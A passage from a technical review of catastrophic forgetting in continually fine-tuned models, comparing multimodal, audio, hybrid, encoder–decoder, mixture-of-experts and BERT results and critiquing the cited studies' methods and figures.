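Wang and colleagues also tracked MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test about images that was not part of the training. JanusPro scored 84.8% before training and 17.5% after the captioning task, but later recovered almost completely. Chameleon fell from 37.6% to 20.7% after captioning and finished at 63.4%. A model that had lost its knowledge would be unlikely to regain it from unrelated questions, so captioning probably disrupted the models' tendency to respond by choosing an answer. Testing only the finished models would have missed both drops. On MMMU, a harder test, JanusPro did not recover, falling from 32.2% before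 training to 15.7% at the end.

All four models learned the tasks in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of a task's content from the effect of its position.

### Damage from one modality to another

Sharing weights matters more when training moves between modalities. After learning the image concepts, Chameleon lost 3.6 points of understanding on average and OmniDiffusion lost 2.4, while JanusPro lost almost none and BAGEL lost none. BAGEL could not have lost any, because the LoRA additions for image concepts went only into weights it doesn't use for understanding.

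JanusPro is the more informative case because its LoRA additions, like Chameleon's, were in the transformer that both jobs share, and were about the same size (37 million trainable weights, against Chameleon's 40 million). So the location and number of the trained weights cannot explain why Chameleon lost more. Chameleon's learning rate for this stage was three times JanusPro's, but it trained for a tenth as many steps per concept.

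JanusPro lost almost nothing on average, but that average also combines gains and losses. Medicine improved by an average of 2.0 points per stage and remote sensing by 1.4, while autonomous driving fell by 2.4.

In the opposite direction, training on the understanding tasks made the models worse at generating images of concepts they had already learned. Chameleon's average score for these personalised images fell from 0.41 to 0.24, a relative loss of 40%. Its score for ordinary images, which any pretrained image generator can produce, fell by only 7%. The order of the four models in the table matches their degree of sharing, although the scores for Chameleon and JanusPro come from three concepts and the scores for the other two come from 19.

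Wang and colleagues also tried storing each concept in a learned prompt of 16 tokens, without changing the model's weights. Training Chameleon on understanding tasks then did no harm to its personalised images. The concepts had therefore been fragile because they were stored in shared weights, not because personalised images are inherently hard to retain. BAGEL did slightly worse than before with this method, losing 0.038 on a measure of similarity to the reference images. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happened because the learned prompt passes through BAGEL's understanding weights, which had changed. Giving each modality its own weights may not fully isolate it if its input comes from another modality.

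*Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models* (Wei, Munir and Marculescu, 2025) traces this damage to the gradient term in the approximation also used for forgetting between text tasks. For one training step on text, that term is −η g_t·g_v, where g_t and g_v are the gradients of the text and image losses and η is the learning rate. If the gradients conflict, g_t·g_v is negative and the term raises the image loss. The product is zero if text and images share no weights.

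Wei and colleagues also measured how training on image generation affects understanding. After ordinary LoRA training on captioned images, Chameleon's accuracy fell from 51.5% to 45.8% on ScienceQA (school science questions), from 23.5% to 12.3% on TextVQA (reading text in photographs), and from 16.5% to zero on ImageNet (naming the main object in a photograph). These losses were 11%, 48% and 100% of the starting scores. With a method that combines separate weights and distillation (a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs), every score stayed within 0.3 points of its starting value.

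The separate weights provided only part of that protection. In the main experiment, Wei and colleagues trained Chameleon on five understanding tasks and measured the effect on the images it generated with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when those images are closer to real ones.

| Training method | FID of generated images | Average forgetting on understanding |
|---|---|---|
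| Before training | 52.1 | – |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.1 | 35.3 |
| Separate LoRA weights for text and images | 54.7 | 32.8 |
| Shared LoRA weights with distillation | 52.8 | 29.9 |

Distillation alone reduced forgetting more than separation alone, in both image generation and understanding. The distillation figures come from a single run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But the result suggests that a model can share weights and retain its image generation if the training explicitly protects it.

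Tasks in different modalities can also help each other, which complete separation prevents. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhang and Tang, 2025) splits the product g_t·g_v into contributions from pairs of tokens, one from each task. The tasks conflicted overall, but some pairs of tokens pulled the weights in compatible directions. Zhang and Tang therefore kept the attention layers shared and gave understanding and generation separate feed-forward experts, plus one that both use. This improved both abilities. Varying the amount of sharing within one model in this way tests its effect better than comparing four released models, which also differ in pretraining.

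### The collapse of personalised images

The largest losses in Wang and colleagues' study occurred within image generation. After each model had learned all 19 concepts, its Q-Align score on the first concept had fallen by between 84% and 90%. BAGEL's score fell by 89%, about as much as the scores of the models with no separation. BAGEL stores all its concepts in the same generation weights, so each new one could overwrite the first.

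The collapse looks more severe on some measures than on others. Similarity between generated and reference images fell by between 36% and 69%. For Chameleon, similarity between the image and the prompt text fell only from 0.21 to 0.18. BAGEL's visual quality score fell by 43%, much less than its Q-Align score, because the model continued to produce plausible pictures of the wrong subject.

These figures cover only the first concept, and the model then learned 18 more. They do not show how much the model forgot of the tenth or the fifteenth, so we cannot tell from them whether forgetting was spread across the concepts or concentrated on the oldest ones.

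Wang and colleagues conclude that generation is more fragile than understanding, but their comparison changes several things at once. The image sequence has 19 stages, while the understanding sequence has seven. Each image concept has at most ten reference images, whereas the understanding tasks have large training sets. The image result tracks the oldest concept, while the understanding result is an average over tasks. Wang and colleagues cite the small amount of data per concept as a reason for the collapse. An experiment to isolate the effect of modality would need the same number of stages and similar amounts of data for both.

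### Whether the tasks that gain most lose most

Wang and colleagues also report that models forgot most on the tasks that fine-tuning had improved most. Chameleon had gained roughly 45 points on each of the three tasks where it later lost the most. JanusPro's losses rose almost steadily with its gains, from 0.1 points (after a gain of 1.6) to 17.3 points (after a gain of 45.8).

A larger gain leaves more to lose, so losses should be measured as a share of each gain. JanusPro lost about 6% of its smallest gain and 38% of its largest, and Chameleon lost between about 26% and 41% of its three largest. Models therefore appear to lose a larger share of large gains, which having more to lose would not explain by itself.

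But the 6% is unreliable because it depends on a difference of 0.1 points. If the smaller loss had been 1.1 points, the share would have been 69%, and the pattern would have reversed. Also, each task had a fixed position in the sequence, so tasks with large gains may also have been followed by more training, or by more damaging training.

Wei and colleagues report scores for each task before, during and after training, which allows an independent check. The table shows the results of ordinary sequential LoRA in two models. The gain is the best score during training minus the score before training, and the loss is the best score minus the final one. The last column of each pair gives the loss divided by the gain.

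| Task, in training order | Chameleon: gain | Chameleon: loss | Share of gain lost | Janus-Pro-1B: gain | Janus-Pro-1B: loss | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 20.9 | 38.5 | 184% | −21.4 | 16.4 | – |
| TextVQA | 15.9 | 22.5 | 142% | 11.1 | 19.3 | 174% |
| ImageNet | 72.9 | 75.7 | 104% | 83.8 | 84.5 | 101% |
| GQA | 23.7 | 4.7 | 20% | 19.8 | 11.0 | 55% |
| VizWiz | 37.7 | last task | – | 29.6 | 8.6 | 29% |

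GQA contains questions about the objects in a scene, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Janus-Pro-1B was later trained on a sixth task, locating objects from descriptions, and could forget VizWiz during that training.

ImageNet had by far the largest gain in both models and also the largest loss, which made up 54% of Chameleon's total loss and 60% of Janus-Pro-1B's. Measured in points, the claim therefore holds for ImageNet but not among the other tasks. In Janus-Pro-1B, VizWiz gained more than GQA but lost less, and ScienceQA lost points even though training had never raised its score above the original.

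The share of the gain lost follows the order of training instead. In both models, each task lost a smaller share than the task before it, including ImageNet in the middle. This pattern did not hold when Wei and colleagues retrained Chameleon with early stopping and a sixth task. TextVQA lost only 39% of its gain, while ImageNet, which came directly after it, lost 102%. They also tried an alphabetical order, in which average forgetting was 33.1 points instead of 35.3, but the averages do not show whether the losses moved to other tasks.

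Shares above 100% mean the model finished worse than it began. Chameleon answered 51.5% of the ScienceQA questions correctly before any of this training and 34.0% afterwards. This drop limits another of Wang and colleagues' conclusions, that models first forget what fine-tuning added while their pretrained abilities remain stable. Ordinary image generation was fairly stable in their experiment, but the released models' ability to answer science questions was not stable in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

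### One harmless run, and the same run in a chain

Testing only after a single fine-tune can give false reassurance. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B on material it handled poorly, so that if they found no damage, it would not simply be because training had barely changed the model. Their targets included Welsh encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts and an anime drawing style.

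After one run on Welsh, perplexity on unseen Welsh text fell from 40.7 to 9.6. The model's scores on general knowledge and image understanding stayed within the margin of error, and it drew almost the same images as before. One run on the anime style was equally harmless, with perplexity on general English text rising only from 13.7 to 13.8. Across five training targets and a wide range of LoRA sizes, the team found no clear damage to untrained abilities, apart from hints of a small loss in image understanding at the strongest settings.

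They then did three training runs in sequence, updating the same LoRA weights each time. They always put the image run second and varied which of the two text runs came first. MMLU tests general knowledge, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present in an image.

| After training on | Welsh perplexity | Medical perplexity | General-text perplexity | MMLU | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
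| Nothing (original model) | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 48.1% | 87.5% |
| **Chain A:** Welsh | 9.56 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 47.7% | 87.0% |
| then anime images | 4,634 | 140 | 230 | 47.2% | 87.3% |
| then medicine | 40.8 | 8.67 | 12.1 | 47.7% | 87.3% |
| **Chain B:** medicine | 40.8 | 8.67 | 11.9 | 48.1% | 86.8% |
| then anime images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 44.0% | 81.9% |
| then Welsh | 9.64 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 46.5% | 87.3% |

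In chain A, the image run raised Welsh perplexity from 9.56 to 4,634, more than a hundred times that of the original model. When given an English sentence to continue, the model produced only blank space, but its MMLU score hardly changed. The scoring method probably explains this, because it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers and doesn't require it to generate text. A model that puts 84% of its probability on a line break, as this one did, can still rank the correct option above the others.

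The damage was larger in chain B and affected the benchmarks too. Chain B's Welsh perplexity exceeded the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so giving every token equal probability would have done better.

The third run repaired performance on general text and the benchmarks but did not restore Welsh. At the end of chain A, Welsh perplexity was 40.8, the same as in a model that had trained only on medicine. Chain B kept some of the medical material, with medical perplexity finishing at 10.9 compared with 12.8 originally. Part of that improvement may come from the Welsh run, which also lowered medical perplexity slightly in chain A. The anime style mostly survived the final text run in both chains. The second run damaged everything the model wrote, but after the third, most of the lasting loss was on the first task.

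Colasurdo and colleagues trace the damage to the loss function. Janus-Pro has two output heads, one that turns the transformer's internal state into text and one that turns it into image tokens. An image run minimises

image error + λ_img KL_img + λ_txt KL_txt

where each KL term measures how far that head's predictions have moved from those of the original model. The researchers set λ_txt to zero, as they did in all the ordinary image runs. Nothing in the formula then depends on the text head's output, and a change to the shared transformer can ruin text without increasing the loss.

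To test this, Colasurdo and colleagues repeated the second run of chain A with λ_txt = 1, using ordinary English text. General-text perplexity finished at 13.5 instead of 230, and the model learned the anime style just as well. Welsh perplexity was 169 instead of 4,634, but still four times that of the original model. Anchoring the text head to the original model cannot preserve Welsh, because the original model barely knew it. They did not try anchoring it to the model as it stood just before the image run, which would be a natural next step.

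Lowering the learning rate was a poor substitute. At a fifth of the original rate, the model learned the anime style much less well, and Welsh perplexity still rose to 669.

The text head was equally unconstrained when the image run started from the original model, yet it was not damaged. Stacking the runs must therefore matter, for reasons the experiment does not show. The cause could be the distance the weights had already moved or the reuse of LoRA weights that were no longer at their starting values. Merging the first run into the model and starting the second with fresh LoRA weights would distinguish these two explanations. The experiment also does not show that the change of modality was necessary, since the middle run always used images.

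Nearly all the results come from a single random seed. Colasurdo and colleagues repeated only the second run of each chain, with a different starting point and data order. The benchmark losses were almost the same, and general-text perplexity reached 270 instead of 230 in chain A and 1,679 instead of 1,950 in chain B. The collapse is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one run, but they did not repeat the experiments that suggest single runs are harmless and the third run repairs the damage.

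These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who also trained the seven-billion-parameter JanusPro on images after understanding tasks and found almost no loss. Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate for images, and added unrelated samples because training failed without them. They tested answers to questions about images rather than perplexity on ordinary text. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, so the two studies don't settle how much this architecture forgets when trained on images.

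### Musical knowledge through audio and through text

Material that a model learns in one modality may be of little use in another. When Colasurdo and colleagues gave the Welsh-trained model image prompts in Welsh, it closed only 3% of the gap between Welsh and English prompts. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model forgets the same knowledge faster if it learned it from text than if it learned it from audio.

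The experiment used questions about pieces of music, such as which instruments are playing or what the mood is. A model could answer each question from either the recording or a written description of it. Four audio-language models first trained on correct answers, using both recordings and descriptions, and then on wrong answers of the same category, such as a different mood, again using both. The test used 500 other questions and scored how close in meaning each answer was to the correct one.

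The text route lost more in all four models:

| Model | Audio: before → after | Text: before → after | Extra loss through text | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.719 → 0.484 | 0.773 → 0.484 | 0.054 | 0.29 |
| SALMONN | 0.746 → 0.514 | 0.790 → 0.514 | 0.044 | 0.29 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.692 → 0.517 | 0.795 → 0.514 | 0.106 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.749 → 0.507 | 0.777 → 0.506 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

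The "after" scores here are the "before" scores minus the reported losses. Cohen's d is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across questions, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. The differences are statistically clear, and three runs of Qwen2-Audio with different seeds gave almost identical results. The gap was wider when measured by the log-probability of the correct answer, with the audio route losing 29% to 42% less than the text route.

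Liu and colleagues ran a series of controls on Qwen2-Audio to rule out other explanations:

| Change to the experiment | Extra loss through text | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 0.29 |
| Wrong answers through audio only | 0.032 | 0.16 |
| Wrong answers through text only | 0.071 | 0.37 |
| Noise in the weights that connect audio to the language model | 0.055 to 0.059 | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Correct answers on an unrelated emotion task, in two versions | 0.050 and 0.058 | 0.32 and 0.39 |
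| Layers 0–8 or layers 10–29 frozen | 0.064 and 0.057 | 0.34 and 0.29 |
| Replay of 5% or 10% of earlier examples | 0.051 to 0.062 | 0.25 to 0.29 |

The gap persisted after every change, including when the wrong answers came only through audio. It was wider when they came only through text. On the emotion task, however, the difference in log-probabilities disappeared.

The effect also varied by type of question. Questions about which sounds a recording contains made up about a fifth of the total but accounted for roughly 60% of the gap in Qwen2-Audio. The effect was small and statistically uncertain in several other categories, but an overall effect remained, though weaker, when Liu and colleagues excluded the category where it was strongest.

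The text route may have lost more simply because it started higher, rather than because of the route itself. In every model, text started with the higher score and both routes finished at practically the same score, so the extra loss through text almost exactly equals the initial gap. The same is true of the runs with replay and with the emotion task, in which the two routes finished within 0.01 of each other. Training may have pushed both routes towards a common low level.

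Liu and colleagues adjusted statistically for how much each route had improved in the first stage of training, and the gap remained. But this adjustment did not account for the level each route had reached. The audio route improved more in all four models and still ended the first stage behind the text route, so the adjustment could not remove the text route's advantage.

In a control that comes close to the comparison needed, Liu and colleagues converted the written descriptions to synthetic speech, so that the model received the same words as text or as audio. Both formats now started at 0.777. Text lost 0.302 and speech lost 0.292, a difference that was not statistically significant. Text did lose more log-probability (0.83 against 0.75), but it had started higher on that measure and still finished slightly ahead. They designed the control to test whether the extra processing stages for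 audio protect knowledge. It also suggests that using text or speech makes little difference to the loss when starting scores are equal.

The scores in this experiment measure only how well a model can still interpret each kind of input. Every model learned through both reading and listening, the test questions were about recordings absent from the training data, and the model was given the recording or its description with each question. To test whether models forget facts learned by reading faster than facts learned by listening, researchers would have to teach the same facts to two copies of a model, one by reading and the other by listening, train both to the same accuracy, and then question them without the recording or description.

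## Experiments that compare language-model architectures

To isolate the effect of architecture, experimenters must train different networks on the same data, in the same order and with comparable settings, and then test them on every earlier task. This is difficult with released language models, which already differ in size and pretraining. Image networks are small enough to train from scratch, so an early comparison used them.

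*Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022) split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each and compared a plain convolutional network with ResNet-18, a deeper network with shortcut connections. The two learned new tasks about equally well, with average accuracies of 76.4% and 74.9% just after training on each task. Average forgetting was 8.7 points in the plain network and 36.8 in ResNet-18. Wider networks forgot less, while deeper ones usually forgot as much or more. Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each network and reported only averages over tasks, which do not show where the losses fell. Later work found that convolutional networks and vision transformers forget different images.

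### Hybrids with attention and recurrence in sequence or in parallel

The two small hybrids that Borobia and colleagues fine-tuned connect their components differently. Qwen3.5-0.8B runs them in sequence, with 18 recurrent layers and six attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each of which runs attention and a state-space component in parallel on the same input and adds the results. Besides the 2,000 conversations, the researchers used 2,000 examples of code and 2,000 of grade-school mathematics, each in a separate run that started from the released weights and used the same LoRA settings.

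The table shows the starting scores and the changes, in percentage points, when LoRA adapters were added to all eligible layers. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K mathematics, ARC science, and HellaSwag common sense.

| Training data | Model | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | Qwen | 48.2% | 29.7% | 73.2% | 41.6% |
| None (starting score) | Falcon | 51.8% | 38.3% | 74.3% | 33.0% |
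| Code | Qwen | +0.4 | −21.9 | −1.0 | +1.8 |
| Code | Falcon | −0.2 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat | Qwen | +0.4 | −15.6 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Chat | Falcon | −0.8 | +4.7 | −1.4 | −4.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen | −0.9 | +7.8 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | Falcon | −0.2 | +12.1 | −3.1 | −2.7 |

Qwen's losses were mostly in mathematics, which accounted for 96% of the points it lost after code training and 78% after chat training. Falcon lost far fewer points after code training, and those losses were spread over all four tests. After chat training, Falcon improved at mathematics, and HellaSwag accounted for two thirds of its losses.

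Falcon was not more robust than Qwen in every case. After mathematics training, it lost 6 points in total on the other three tests, while Qwen lost 0.9. HellaSwag questions have four options, so chance is 25%, and Falcon started only 8 points above that. Its 4.3-point drop after chat training was more than half of that margin, while the same drop was about a quarter of Qwen's margin.

The pattern also held when Borobia and colleagues put LoRA adapters into only some of the components. After chat training, Qwen lost between 3.9 and 16.0 points on GSM8K, depending on the placement, while Falcon gained between 4.7 and 10.9. Falcon finished below its starting HellaSwag score in 17 of 18 runs. However, all 18 comparisons use the same starting score, so if that score was too high by chance, every run would appear to show a loss.

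The tests were small, with only 128 to 256 questions for GSM8K. Even with 128 questions, Qwen's 21.9-point drop is more than four times its standard error, so the choice of questions cannot explain it. Falcon's changes of −2.3 and +4.7 points are within sampling error. Each result comes from a single run.

Borobia and colleagues attribute the contrast to topology, the way the components connect. In Qwen, changing a recurrent layer alters the input to every later layer. In Falcon, changing one branch does not alter the input to the other branch of the same block, but it still affects every later block because the blocks are stacked.

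The results for single components only partly support this explanation. After code training, Qwen lost 19.5 points on GSM8K when only its recurrent layers were trained, compared with 11.3 for attention alone and 9.4 for feed-forward layers alone. After chat training, it lost 5.5 points with recurrent layers alone and 15.2 with feed-forward layers alone. If the recurrent layers were the fragile part of a sequential hybrid, training them alone should have caused the largest loss both times.

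Qwen's mathematics score is also a doubtful measure of forgetting, because it sometimes fell after training on mathematics. Training attention alone raised the score by 10.2 points and training feed-forward layers alone raised it by 8.6, but training both together lowered it by 14.8. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the two components adapted in incompatible ways. The model may also have changed how it writes or ends its answers, which could affect GSM8K in particular because it requires a worked solution, while the other three tests are multiple choice. Reading the wrong answers and repeating the runs with other seeds would help to distinguish between these explanations.

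The training also differed slightly. In Falcon, LoRA left out two parts of the state-space component, partly because training had been unstable when they were included. This may have protected some of the most sensitive weights in Falcon, the model that appeared more robust. A proper test of topology would pretrain two hybrids of the same size on the same data, varying only how their components are arranged.

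### Encoder–decoder and decoder-only models

An encoder–decoder transformer reads the input with one stack of layers and writes the output with another, while a decoder-only transformer processes both as a single text with one stack. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared mT0, an encoder–decoder model, with BLOOMZ, a decoder-only model. Both had already been trained on similar data to follow instructions, and were then trained on five writing tasks in a fixed order, starting with text simplification and ending with headline writing.

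| Test | mT0-3.7B, before → after | BLOOMZ-3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 31.0% → 20.1% | 30.0% → 24.3% |
| Reasoning (six tests) | 48.6% → 38.4% | 56.2% → 47.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 41.1% → 30.5% | 48.3% → 31.4% |

Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the relative loss in performance, averaged over five training stages. The encoder-decoder model mT0 lost more of its performance than the decoder-only model BLOOMZ on knowledge (20.2% against 14.6%) and reasoning (16.7% against 11.1%), while their losses on reading comprehension were nearly equal. Luo and colleagues suggest that decoder-only models may retain more. However, the differences were about one percentage point or less between the versions with about a billion parameters.

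The knowledge result does not support this suggestion. MMLU questions have four options, so chance is 25%. BLOOMZ finished at chance and mT0 below it, so both lost their entire margin above chance. A model that scores below chance probably has a problem with how it answers. On the reading test, which also has four options, BLOOMZ lost 73% of its margin above chance and mT0 lost 66%. Reasoning was the only area where BLOOMZ both started higher and lost fewer points than mT0.

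In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder–decoder model, M2M-124 (615 million parameters), and a decoder-only model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 54 million sentence pairs between English and Javanese, Malay or Tagalog. They then tested translation into Indonesian, which was absent from the fine-tuning data. M2M-124 lost nearly all of its ability to translate into Indonesian, while Qwen's forgetting was modest.

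The models also differ in that M2M-124 uses a special token to specify the target language, while Qwen uses a written instruction. Liu and Niehues therefore retrained Qwen with tokens like those of M2M-124. Qwen's average on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, was 64.0 before fine-tuning, 65.3 after fine-tuning with instructions, and 60.9 after fine-tuning with tokens. They conclude that the ability to follow instructions protects a model from forgetting more than its architecture does.

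That average combines four translation directions. Liu and Niehues report one of them separately, so readers can calculate the mean of the other three. The table uses BLEU, which counts overlapping words.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B | English to Indonesian | Javanese, Malay and Tagalog to Indonesian (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuned with instructions | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned with tokens | 14.0 | 2.3 |

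Translation from English improved with either method, while scores for translation from Javanese, Malay and Tagalog fell by more than half. Written instructions mainly increased the gain from English and hardly reduced the losses from the other languages. These losses probably occurred because the fine-tuning data always paired those three languages with English, so the model could learn to answer them in English whatever language the prompt requested. English was paired with three target languages, which made the model less likely to learn to answer in only one.

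### The layers a model needs and the layers training changes

Transformers and state-space models may also forget through different parts of the network. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, measured two properties of each layer ℓ:

Necessity: N(ℓ) = loss with layer ℓ bypassed − ordinary loss

Plasticity: P(ℓ) = ‖ΔW(ℓ)‖

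A layer's necessity is high if the pretrained model performs much worse without it. Its plasticity is the size of the change ΔW(ℓ) that fine-tuning makes to its weights. Alignment is the rank correlation between necessity and plasticity across layers. It is 1 if both measures rank the layers in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Alignment was negative in every transformer up to 14 billion parameters. These models depended most on their early layers, but fine-tuning mainly changed the late ones. Alignment was close to zero in two transformers with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and positive in four state-space models from the Mamba family. The signs stayed the same when Abbes and colleagues replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning.

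One hybrid, Zamba2-2.7B, showed both patterns. Nine of its 54 blocks contain attention, and these received 36% of the total LoRA update but accounted for only 10% of the total necessity. Attention may therefore be a relatively safe place to store new material in a hybrid. Consistent with this, both hybrids tested by Borobia and colleagues learned mathematics best when only the attention layers were trained.

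To test whether plasticity affects forgetting, Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a task A and then on a task B, updating only the six most plastic or the six least plastic layers. They divided the model's perplexity on task A after learning B by its perplexity on A just before learning B, so a ratio of 1 means no forgetting.

| Model family | Layers trained | Perplexity on A before learning B | Forgetting ratio |
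|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Most plastic | 1.71 | 3.24 |
| Transformers | Least plastic | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Mamba-style models | Most plastic | 6.53 | 2.11 |
| Mamba-style models | Least plastic | 6.73 | 2.00 |

In a comparison of models with about three billion parameters, the choice of layers made a clear difference in transformers (p < 0.001) but not in Mamba-style models (p = 0.45). Abbes and colleagues attribute the transformer result to a bottleneck in which training on both tasks changes the same few late layers, so learning the second task partly overwrites the first.

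Transformers also learned task A better through their most plastic layers, so they had more performance to lose. Abbes and colleagues argue that the 17% gap in starting perplexity is too small to explain a 39% gap in forgetting. Multiplying the averages gives a final task A perplexity of roughly 5.5 with the most plastic layers and 4.7 with the least plastic ones, so the models that had learned the task better ended up worse at it.

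The contrast between the families is less certain. A p-value of 0.45 does not prove there is no effect, and the Mamba-style result varied between models. In the 790-million-parameter version, the median forgetting ratio was 2.21 for the most plastic layers and 1.68 for the least plastic, a gap proportionally almost as large as the average gap in transformers. The Mamba-style models also had much higher perplexity on task A before they learned B, although perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers.

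Because the probe has only one old task, it locates the damage within the network but cannot show which of several tasks would lose performance. To show that, the experimenters would need to train the same layers on several tasks and report the loss on each.

### Why mixtures of experts still forget

A mixture of experts should resist forgetting because each token uses, and therefore changes, only a few experts. *SAME* (2026), which studies multimodal models that learn new instructions in sequence, identifies two ways this protection fails. In expert drift, later tasks change experts that earlier tasks still use. In router drift, later training changes how the router assigns inputs to experts, so old inputs can go to experts that were never trained to handle them. Fixed weights for each modality avoid router drift but not expert drift.

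Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to attention. Each attention head produces a slice of the token's representation, and the model joins these slices into one vector, which the router uses to choose an expert. Simple classifiers could recover the text's domain and stance from this vector, as well as the token's frequency and position. Different heads contributed most to different properties. A router that makes one choice per token has to send many combinations of these properties to the same expert.

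Sharing an expert among combinations of token properties is harmful if the combinations require different changes to its weights. Chen and colleagues found that average gradient directions were similar for two random samples of tokens with the same combination, but nearly unrelated for different combinations. Routes that mixed more combinations also had larger increases in loss on old tasks. This is only a correlation, so they tested the explanation by giving each slice its own router and experts.

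The new design has far more possible routes than an ordinary mixture with four experts, and that alone could reduce forgetting. To control for this, Chen and colleagues built an ordinary mixture with a matched number of parameters that chooses five of 26 experts for each token. This allows 65,780 choices, compared with 65,536 in the new design. On the eight TRACE tasks, backward transfer was −11.2 points for the four-expert mixture, −9.3 for the matched mixture and −4.5 for the new design. Most of the improvement therefore came from routing the slices separately.

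Most of the benefit appears to have come from one task, FOMC, which asks whether statements from the US central bank favour tighter or looser policy. The matched mixture's final score on FOMC was 40.5%, and the new design's was 67.3%. On each of the other seven tasks, the two models' scores differed by less than 5 points, and neither model was ahead on all of them. If both models had first learned FOMC equally well, that task would account for 70% to 80% of the difference in backward transfer. Chen and colleagues also used FOMC as one of the two datasets for developing their explanation, so a test on other tasks would be more convincing.

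The advantage nearly disappeared in a model with eight billion parameters, where backward transfer was −5.5 with four experts and −5.1 with separate routers. At both sizes, the researchers added experts to an ordinary pretrained transformer and froze its original weights. Since the attention weights were frozen, attention caused forgetting through the way it mixed the router's input. Models pretrained as mixtures of experts may behave differently.

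### The number of trainable layers

The results of a comparison can also depend on how much of the network is trained. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) used ResNet-18 throughout and trained its last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. At each depth, they ranked five methods for reducing forgetting according to final accuracy, using five image datasets and 11 task orders per dataset.

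Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the number of pairs of methods they place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average τ between rankings at different training depths was lowest on pictures of clothing, at 0.49, and highest on handwritten Japanese characters, at 0.79, among the five datasets. On average, a change of depth reversed about a quarter of the ten pairs of methods on the clothing pictures and about a tenth on the characters. The rankings from the shallowest and deepest training disagreed most.

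Iordache and colleagues found that forgetting generally rose with depth, but their study included no language models. They used the same settings at every depth, so some methods may have dropped in the rankings because those settings suited them badly.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) varied the trainable part of BERT-base, an older 12-layer language model that reads text but does not generate it. The model learned four tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, in this order: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST-2 (whether a review is positive).

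| Weights trained | Number of weights | Average forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 14.8 million | 14.8 |
| Last layer | 7.7 million | 13.2 |
| Last layer without its attention | 5.3 million | 5.2 |
| No layers, only the output classifier | 0.6 million | 3.1 |
| LoRA additions in all layers | 0.3 million | 2.6 |

Pandey emphasises the share of frozen weights and notes that forgetting dropped markedly once that share passed about 95%. But the largest drop in the table came from freezing the attention weights of a single layer, so the kind of weights trained may matter as much as the number.

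In the main experiment, with five random seeds, average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. The LoRA models seem to have learned very little, so their low forgetting is weak evidence that LoRA protects against it. Their final accuracy averaged 59.5%, so they must have scored only about 60% just after learning each task, compared with about 79% for the fully fine-tuned models. Always giving the most common answer on each task would also score about 60%. Both methods used the same learning rate, which can keep LoRA models from learning much because rates that suit full fine-tuning are often too low for LoRA.

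### GLUE results task by task

Pandey also reports that BERT, with full fine-tuning, lost 23.7 points on MRPC, 21.4 on CoLA and 14.4 on RTE. The effective number of forgotten tasks is 2.9 out of a possible 3, so the forgetting was spread almost evenly. BERT lost the least on RTE, even though that task came first and there was more time to forget it. RTE is hard for a model of this size, so BERT may have had less to lose on it.

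When Pandey extended the LoRA sequence to six tasks, forgetting averaged only 5.6 points, but MRPC alone lost about 36. An average loss of 5.6 points across the five earlier tasks is a net loss of 28, so the other four must have gained about 8 points in total.

Even this extreme concentration may not represent lost knowledge. About 68% of the sentence pairs in MRPC's validation set are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering "paraphrase" to always answering "not a paraphrase" would fall to about 32% accuracy, a loss of about 37 points. Pandey reports losses of 35.8 to 37.5 points, and forgetting jumped as soon as the model trained on QNLI, another task with two possible answers. Most likely, the model had only learned a default answer for MRPC, and training on QNLI reversed it.

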